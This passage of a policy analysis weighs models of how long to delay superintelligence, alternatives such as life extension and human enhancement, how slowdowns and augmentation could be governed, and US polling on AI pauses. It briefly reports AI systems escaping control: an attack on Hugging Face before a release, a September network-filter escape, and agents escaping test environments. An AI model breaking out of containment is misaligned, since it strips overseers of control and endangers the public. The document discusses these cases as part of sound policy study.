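In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

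The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the long life is worth about 33 undiscounted years and the ordinary one about 18, so the limit falls to 44%. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. They should wait as long as another year removes more risk than it costs in lives, which gives a best delay of

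*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400, and the best delay comes out at eight months.

Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly chance of dying of 1/40, or 2.5%, although most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. That is more than three times today's death rate of 0.76%, so it makes a short wait look far deadlier than it is. In the table, the first figure in each cell is Bostrom's and the second uses today's death rate.

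| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none / none | 8 months / 11 years | 9 years / 20 years |
| 50% | 7 months / 2.4 years | 2.6 years / 4.4 years | 3.9 years / 5.7 years |
| 90% | 8 months / 1.2 years | 1.3 years / 1.8 years | 1.7 years / 2.2 years |

The longest delays would be a few years shorter in practice, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the model supports considerably longer delays than Bostrom's own figures suggest, under the same moral assumptions. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he does advise readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

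In Bostrom's model, an early launch is best when safety research is either very fast or very slow. If research removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best delay is zero even at a starting risk of 50%, because people would die waiting for a very small reduction in risk. The discount rate matters here too, and at 3% a year the best delay in the same case is 29 years.

### When to use the time

A year of delay may be worth more at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after developers have a system that could be deployed as AGI, because they could then test the real system and use it to help with the research. He thinks they would solve the easiest problems within weeks or months, and that progress would slow down after about a year. In most of his scenarios, the best policy includes a pause of months or a few years once that system exists, and in many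 it also includes speeding up beforehand.

This plan requires that people can safely study the finished system before releasing it. But a system can do damage before its release, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a much more capable system to be beyond control by that point.

A last-moment pause also requires companies or governments to stop when stopping is hardest. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take precautions, partly because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any lead is now only a few months long. People who doubt that anyone would stop at the last moment have a reason to slow down earlier, even if each month of delay adds less safety than it would later.

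### What faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones considers prosperity as well as survival. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk. For the average American, he puts a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption at $40,000, a ratio of about 6. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra money.

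How quickly it rises depends on γ, economists' measure of how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, at a total risk of extinction of about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. With a yearly risk of 2%, the limiting ratio is only 5, so Americans should not start.

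In a second model, all the risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

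If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of death from AI. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because they offset the risk of death directly and don't lose value as people get richer. The economic case for developing AI quickly therefore depends mostly on medical advances.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and he admits many people would disagree. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), a summary and extension for non-economists. In August 2025 he reported that an error in the code had kept it from finding the best pause overall. The corrected code gives a pause as the best choice in some cases where the original gave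 none.

### Other ways to keep people alive

If longer life is the main reason to hurry, it matters whether people could get it another way. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky denies that people must either gamble now or never have the benefits. He would speed up gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow medical AI, and preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, in the hope that later medicine could revive them. He adds that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure.

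Brain preservation could, in theory, make delay much less harmful. If everyone used it and it worked half the time, the break-even figure would fall by half. But only a few hundred people have been preserved so far, and nobody knows whether they can be revived. In a reply to comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he thinks current methods may have a decent chance of working, but he sees formidable social obstacles.

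He has more hope for medicine that slows ageing. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting 10 years does now. One commenter complains that he models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely such an advance is. This gap is serious because the advance could change his answer by decades. Another commenter would rather raise human intelligence, which might produce better medicine as well as safer AI. That would probably come too late for most people who are old today, but it might help those who are young.

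### When future generations count

The answer is very different if people who don't yet exist also matter. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should still put safety before speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of the future, while a catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of ten million years.

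Other dangers limit how long even a utilitarian should wait, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could also end civilisation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these dangers with the risk from AI. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk is just under 1%. That takes 29 years from a starting point of 20%. If the other dangers are five times as great, people should stop waiting after 14 years, when the AI risk is about 4.5%. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few per cent.

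Few people hold either moral view in its pure form, and even a modest concern for the future can make the best delay much longer. One commenter on Bostrom's 2026 paper assumed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, this assumption lengthens the best delay from eight months to about 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate, and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

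Another commenter calls it sociopathic to ignore future people in such a decision. Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and wanted to work out what it implies. He also thinks the view describes real politics better than equal concern for everyone who might ever live, since governments spend far more on their present citizens. The commenter answers that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The commenter's argument is stronger, because the calculation with a 10% sacrifice shows how much even limited concern for future people matters.

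Personal interest doesn't determine people's views either. At 58, Olle Häggström would benefit more than most people from an early cure for ageing, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Would AI successors be a loss?

One critic within the effective altruism movement argues that the usual utilitarian case for delay seems to rest on an unstated preference for the human species. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nothing of value behind, but AI systems that replaced humans might build a civilisation of their own. If those systems had experiences or preferences that matter morally, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their well-being too. The critic compares replacement by AI to each generation dying and leaving the world to the next, and concludes that the main loss in both cases is the deaths of people now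 alive. Those people might gain more from fast medical progress than from a pause.

Critics dispute the comparison between AI systems and children. Children inherit much of their parents' biology and culture, so they are likely to value many of the same things, while an AI system that has escaped its makers' control may value something quite different. It may also have no experiences at all. And people alive today may have no right to give away what they owe to their descendants.

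The critic answers that AI systems learn from human writing, and that their civilisation could turn out better than a human one as easily as worse. Neither side should assume the answer without evidence. But uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the case for delay. If an AI civilisation would on average be worth half as much as a human one, lowering the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of five million years. The critic's objection succeeds only if an AI civilisation would on average be worth almost exactly as much as a human one, or more. A utilitarian who is unsure also has a reason to wait, because people can hand the world over to AI later but probably couldn't take it back.

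The critic also asks us to compare two futures. In the first, everyone now alive gets a century of happy life, then dies painlessly and is replaced by conscious aliens. In the second, they get two years of misery and are replaced by new humans. Most people would probably prefer the first, which suggests they don't value the species above everything else. They may still value it, though, since the enormous difference in suffering could explain their choice.

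### Months of delay and points of risk

No model uses a measured estimate of how much risk a delay of a given length removes. Bostrom tries rates of safety progress from 0 to 99% a year, and Jones calls his own yearly risks "completely made up". Yet whether a delay is worth it depends largely on how much risk it removes, so two people who agree on how dangerous AI is can still disagree about waiting. If a year of research removes half of the remaining risk, a one-year delay saves lives among people now alive whenever the risk is above about 1.5%. If it removes a tenth, the risk has to be above 7%, and if it removes a hundredth, above 43%.

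Acemoglu and Lensman's model assumes that society learns about a danger as time passes, but nobody can observe how often superintelligence kills everyone. Researchers could measure substitutes, such as how often agents escape from test environments before and after a pause, or how many deliberately hidden flaws auditors find in a model. The network-filter escape in September showed that OpenAI's summer measures had not fixed everything, but it did not show how much, if at all, the chance of a catastrophe had fallen. A company could also get better at preventing visible failures without reducing hidden ones. A short delay would only have to reduce the risk slightly to be worthwhile, and no test could detect so small a reduction.

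Delay could even raise the risk. Bostrom warns that a pause could come so early that people refuse a later, more useful one, or could exempt national security, which would move the work into the military. He also worries that a pause may never end. Officials could keep postponing a launch they intend to make, and those in control might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

The value of halting AI to enhance people depends on how much ordinary research would reduce the risk during the halt and how much the enhanced researchers would reduce it, both of which are unknown. If the risk is 50%, ordinary research removes none of it, and the enhanced researchers have a one-in-five chance of removing all of it, the plan lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. For people now alive, that is enough to justify a 20-year halt, which requires a reduction of 8.9 points, but not a 30-year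 halt, which requires 14.7.

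## How the two responses compare as things to govern

Anyone who adds up the lives a policy would save and lose is assuming that somebody can carry it out. A 20-year halt that collapses after five years doesn't provide 20 years of safety, and a genetic programme that parents won't join produces no researchers. The table compares all seven cases on the same practical questions.

| Case | What must someone control? | Soonest effect | Who consents, and for whom? | Can it be undone? | If one country stays out | Who gains power |
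|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company slowdown | One company's own training | Days | Executives, for the company | Yes, at once | Its companies keep going | Faster rivals |
| National law | A handful of developers | Months | Legislators, for citizens | Yes, by repeal | It may catch up within one to three years | The regulator |
| International halt | Large stocks of AI chips, and research | A year or more | Governments, for everyone | Yes, but progress may then jump | Fatal if it is the US or China | Washington and Beijing |
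| Brain implants | Manufacturers and surgeons | Now for paralysis, unknown for stronger thinking | Adults, for themselves | Partly, by surgery | Customers travel there | Device makers |
| AI tools | A few providers, very many users | Now | Users or their employers | Yes, while people keep their skills | Little changes elsewhere | Providers |
| Genetic enhancement | Thousands of clinics | About 2050 | Parents, for children | Not for the child | Customers travel there | Clinics and families who can pay |
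| Halt plus enhancement | Chips, research and clinics | The halt in a year or more, the researchers about 2050 | Governments for everyone, parents for children | The halt yes, the genes no | The halt may fail | Enforcers, later perhaps the enhanced |

### Few companies, many clinics

Even one violation by an AI developer could be a catastrophe, which limits the advantage of having few developers to watch. Suppose that five AI developers and 5,000 fertility clinics are each under a ban, and that each has a 2% chance per year of breaking it undetected. The clinics would commit about 100 violations a year, each affecting a few people. The developers would commit one every ten years on average, with a 64% chance of at least one within a decade. The developers therefore need inspectors on site, while licensing and malpractice suits may be enough for the clinics.

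A country that stays out of an international agreement also causes different problems for enhancement than for AI. If one country allows embryo editing, some foreigners will travel there for it, and their governments will be unable to regulate a few births. The people who stay at home are in no new danger. If one country builds a superintelligence that escapes control, people in every other country are in danger too. National rules therefore work better for enhancement than for AI when countries disagree.

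### Taking it back

Temporary measures are the easiest to try first because companies can resume training within a day of ending a pause, although nobody can bring back the people who died waiting for a cure. Implants are harder to reverse, and the patient doesn't always decide whether to keep one. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, joined a trial of an implant that warned her of coming seizures. After the manufacturer, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device although she wanted to keep it.

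Genetic changes are permanent for the child, but later generations may lose them, because a person with one edited copy of a gene passes it to half of her children on average. Removing an edit from a whole population would mean controlling who has children with whom, which no decent government would attempt.

### Consent

Unlike an adult who agrees to brain surgery, a child can't agree to the genes her parents chose for her. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that choosing a child's genes differs from giving her an ambitious upbringing, because a teenager can argue with her parents' plans and reject them. She can't do that with the genes they chose, so she may never feel that her life is entirely her own.

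Children do not consent to their genes, whether or not someone chose them. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), the philosophers Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler suggest that parents should favour abilities that are useful in almost any life, and should not narrow the child's options. Intelligence meets that standard fairly well. A genetic version of Yudkowsky and Soares's plan meets it less well, because it would enhance children in the hope that they will work on alignment, and some of them may prefer other work.

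Habermas's objection is also weaker against selection than against editing. If the parents had picked another embryo, this child would not exist, so she can't complain that they changed her.

Slowdowns also raise problems of consent. A treaty between the United States and China could affect how long a cancer patient in Kenya waits for a cure, though she has no say in either government. But she hasn't consented to the risks of frontier AI either, so leaving developers unrestricted doesn't solve the problem.

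### An advantage that families can buy

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in *Foreign Policy* in 2004, named transhumanism as one of the world's most dangerous ideas and suggested that equality might be the first thing it harmed. In his view, equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence beneath their differences in looks and talent. People who had changed that essence might claim more rights, and everyone else would have weaker grounds for refusing those claims.

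Buchanan replies that moral status depends on meeting a threshold. Anyone who can give reasons and answer for her actions has full rights, and greater intelligence adds nothing, which is why a physicist gets one vote like everyone else. This philosophical argument seems right to most people who believe in equal rights. But Fukuyama's worry is partly about politics, and powerful groups have often denied rights to people who plainly met the threshold.

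Michael Sandel, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks unequal access isn't the deepest problem. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007) he compares talent to health insurance. Healthy people help pay sick people's costs partly because nobody knows who will fall ill next, and if a genetic test could tell them, the healthy would leave the scheme. Similarly, people who regard their talents as luck have a reason to share what those talents earn. If parents could buy talent, successful people might feel they owed others nothing. Today's embryo selection leaves nearly all of that luck in place, since a child chosen from ten embryos may still turn out below average, so Sandel's argument applies mainly to much stronger technology.

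How much of a purchased advantage families pass on depends on whom people marry. Suppose selection adds 5 IQ points. If two selected people have a child without selecting again, the child keeps all 5 points on average. If only one parent was selected, the child keeps 2.5, and the advantage soon disappears. But if selected families marry each other and select again each generation, the gap could approach 15 points, or one standard deviation, after three generations, which would take most of a century.

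A subsidy could prevent this. In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), Buchanan argues that governments will often want enhancements to spread, as they did with literacy, because a more productive person also benefits other people. If IVF and embryo testing cost $25,000 per child, paying for all 3.6 million American births a year would cost $90 billion. That is roughly a tenth of what American public schools spend, so the government could conceivably fund it. However, every mother would need hormone treatment and a surgical procedure. Current scores also predict far less for people without European ancestry, so equal access would still give white families most of the benefit.

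Some of the benefit of enhancement would also cancel out. Laboratory Equipment's *U.S. Citizens Interested in Genetic Technologies to Enhance Child Intelligence* reports that in a survey published in *Science* in 2023, 38% of Americans said they would use embryo screening to improve a child's chance of getting into a top-100 college, and 28% would use gene editing. (Progress Educational Trust gives higher figures for the same survey, 43% and a third.) Because colleges have a fixed number of places, if every family used the same service, applicants would be somewhat abler but no child's chance of admission would improve, and a family that refused would fall behind. If enhanced people developed better medicine or solved the alignment problem, everybody would benefit, so whether enhancement is a wasteful contest depends on what people do with it.

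The philosopher Julian Savulescu goes further than Buchanan. In *Procreative Beneficence* (2001) he argues that couples should select the child who can expect the best life, even if this increases inequality. He has also imagined a brilliant child who becomes average because her parents don't bother to give her a cheap food supplement. The same supplement would make another couple's average child brilliant, but they don't bother either. Most people blame the first couple, and Savulescu thinks they should blame the second equally, since both children lose the same thing.

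The example applies to anything that improves an existing child cheaply and safely. Embryo selection is expensive, and it replaces one possible child with another rather than improving an existing one. Parents who refuse it have harmed nobody, although Savulescu would still say they made the worse choice.

AI tools are much easier to share. *Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied customer-service staff who got an AI assistant. The least experienced workers became about a third more productive, while the best hardly improved. That narrows the gap between workers, but not the gap between workers and the companies that own the models.

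### Officials with a veto, companies with a switch

The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar shows how much authority a strict slowdown needs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, suspend work on the most advanced systems until the department wrote its rules, and then require federal approval to deploy them. Some violations could bring 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already exceeds people at many cognitive tasks, so officials and courts enforcing a law with prison sentences would have a lot of discretion in how they interpret the first half of that definition.

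An AI agency could silence its critics, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did. From 1946 the commission controlled both nuclear materials and nuclear secrets. In 1954 it withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and had since opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The government annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. The critics an AI agency silenced might also be the ones who thought it was moving too fast.

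Leaving augmentation unregulated doesn't avoid concentrated power, because the owner of the device and its software then makes the rules. Second Sight, an American company, stopped making its retinal implants and nearly went bankrupt. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that this left more than 350 people with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair or upgrade.

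Users might find it harder to resist a thriving implant company than a failing one. Neuralink's implant already works with Grok, and Musk controls both. Someone who relied on such a system for memory or judgement would find it very hard to switch supplier, and its owner could change the price, the permitted uses or the advice itself. AI tools carry the same risk to a lesser extent, because users can switch without surgery.

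A regulator's power is at least public, and people can challenge its orders in court, whereas customers of an implant company have mostly agreed to its terms in advance. Governments could require manufacturers to set aside money for long-term support, let other companies' software run on their devices, and get customers' separate consent before an update changes what the device does to the brain. Those rules would need far less enforcement than an AI halt, which would require inspectors and prison terms, so this part of the problem looks more manageable.

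The same people can also gain both kinds of power. If a slowdown protected the leading AI companies from newcomers and the government left augmentation unregulated, Musk and Altman could dominate both AI and augmentation.

### Racing to upgrade people

Augmentation can also become a race between states. In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to develop brain-computer interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery. The agency listed drone control and cyber defence among the possible uses, and funded six research teams the next year.

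China has made the technology an industrial goal. In 2025, seven government departments published a plan that aims for technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. In 2024, Emily Mullin reported in *Wired* that Chinese ethics guidelines allow non-medical uses, such as improving attention and memory. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences in December 2021, alleging work on "purported brain-control weaponry".

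Human augmentation is not yet a contest like the one in AI, where frontier systems can already break into real networks. Today's best brain implants let a person move a cursor about as fast as with a mouse, so a military that falls behind in implants gives up very little advantage. A lead in genetic enhancement would take a generation to matter, which leaves rivals plenty of time to copy it.

Rumours of a rival's enhancement programme can create pressure even if the programme doesn't exist. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that countries which hold back from enhancement may fear becoming cognitive backwaters. In 2013 *Vice* ran an article headlined "China Is Engineering Genius Babies". The project behind it, at the Chinese sequencing company BGI, was not engineering babies. It was studying the DNA of about 2,000 very able people, many of them American, which was far too few to find variants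 with tiny effects. But a government would have trouble disproving such a story, because although it can show inspectors its data centres, a genetic programme could be in any of a thousand clinics.

An AI treaty could make this worse. If the United States and China could no longer compete by training larger models, they would probably put some of that money and ambition into enhancing soldiers and scientists. That might be a good exchange, since enhanced people would arrive slowly and couldn't copy themselves onto other computers, but soldiers would be less free to refuse. In 2002, American combat pilots signed consent forms for the stimulant dextroamphetamine. They could decline it, but their commander could then judge them unfit for the mission. A pilot who turned down an implant might be in the same position.

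### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want AI to go more slowly, and the share who want it to stop depends on what other answers the poll offers. Sources for the table below include *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rest of Quinnipiac's answers come from Elbalad, an Egyptian news site. Two Common Dreams articles report the other polls. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* covers Politico's, and *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* covers one by Data for Progress, a progressive firm.

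| Poll | Sample and date | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June 2026 | Mandatory standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | The same | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Politico | Americans, September 2026 | Pause more advanced models, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
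| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow, 14% keep, 5% speed up |

Support for some kind of ban or stop ranges from 21%, when respondents were also offered a milder rule, to 68%, when they could only answer yes or no. The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with data centres. 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% when the alternative had safeguards.

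Survey questions without trade-offs also let people agree with every option. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, which covers its October 2025 survey, reports that 73% of respondents support slow, heavily regulated development and 64% want an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. At least 37% must have supported both. They may want a pause followed by slow development, or they may just want more caution in general.

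These polls consistently lean toward caution, though. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 Americans, in which 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported that more than half of voters still opposed companies building it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an AP-NORC poll published in October, in which 64% of adults chose "too fast", including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans.

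China complicates this. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most people thought the United States must develop AI faster than China and very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Elbalad reports that in Quinnipiac's poll, 69% called competing with China important, but 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race. Many people evidently want the United States to slow down and stay ahead, which is possible only while the American lead lasts or if China slows down too.

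The poll answers fit binding national standards and pacing better than a halt lasting decades. They don't fit self-regulation, since 74% in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 86% backed independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The pollsters didn't tell people that a delay might postpone cures for their own diseases, so the polls can't show how long they would wait.

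Americans are less supportive of brain implants. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) reports a survey of 10,260 adults, which Gizmodo dates to late 2021, on the widespread use of chips that would let people process information more quickly and accurately. Respondents called this a bad idea for society by 56% to 13%, and 78% wouldn't want such a chip themselves. Six in ten thought most people would feel pressure to get one if use became widespread, and 57% expected a wider gap between rich and poor. But 77% favoured implants that help paralysed people move.

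These answers are five years old and predate ChatGPT and Neuralink's first human patient. People who have since watched a paralysed man play computer games by thought may now view the idea more favourably. Design also matters, since 59% said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if they needed no surgery. Merge Labs' plan to use ultrasound would suit the second group.

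Opinion on embryo selection is more divided. Harvard Medical School's *Study Reveals Mixed Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* reports a survey published in May 2024 in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported screening for disease risk and about a third approved of predicting other traits. In EPPC's *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), four in five voters had at least some concerns. EPPC is a conservative think tank that wants restrictions, and its figure includes voters who had only some concerns.

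People may distinguish less between disease and other traits than such surveys suggest. In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026), participants choosing which embryo to implant relied on medical and non-medical information to a similar extent. A group of 623 Chinese participants showed similar patterns. Savulescu is one of the researchers, but the journal approved the hypotheses and analysis plan before the team collected the data.

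Opinion may also change as quickly as it did on IVF. Most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, but over 60% supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth (*Science* survey researchers, quoted in BioEdge, 2025).

Majority support matters more for a slowdown than for enhancement, because a slowdown requires laws, which need broad support. Enhancement requires only that sellers can operate legally and that some people want to buy. In Pew's survey, just 20% of American adults wanted a brain chip, but that is more than 50 million people, enough to support a very large industry even though most of the country dislikes it.

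### Which response needs the other

AI tools are useful without a slowdown, although a slower pace would probably extend the period in which people still add something to the tools' work. Implants for paralysis don't need a slowdown either, but implants meant to keep healthy people level with AI probably do. Genetic enhancement and brain emulation need the longest halt to help with alignment, although parents will keep buying embryo tests whatever happens to AI.

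Most slowdown plans don't need augmentation. Anthropic's delay, Amodei's waiting period, Aguirre's caps and the AI Futures Project's scenario all leave the safety work to unaugmented people, helped by existing AI. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues could end without augmentation if ordinary researchers solved alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that ordinary researchers can, so in their plan a halt without augmentation might have no good ending. OpenAI's movable limit is an intermediate case, because either human progress or better safety methods could raise it.

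Supporters of enhancement need a slowdown more than anyone else does, but many of the people who would vote for one dislike enhancement. Faith leaders and Steve Bannon support the Statement on Superintelligence. In Pew Research Center's survey, 81% of highly religious Americans said that enhancing the mind with brain chips meddles with nature and crosses a line. A bill that paused AI and paid for human enhancement would probably lose many of the votes that a pause alone could win, so the enhancement money would have to come later, from another bill or from private investors.
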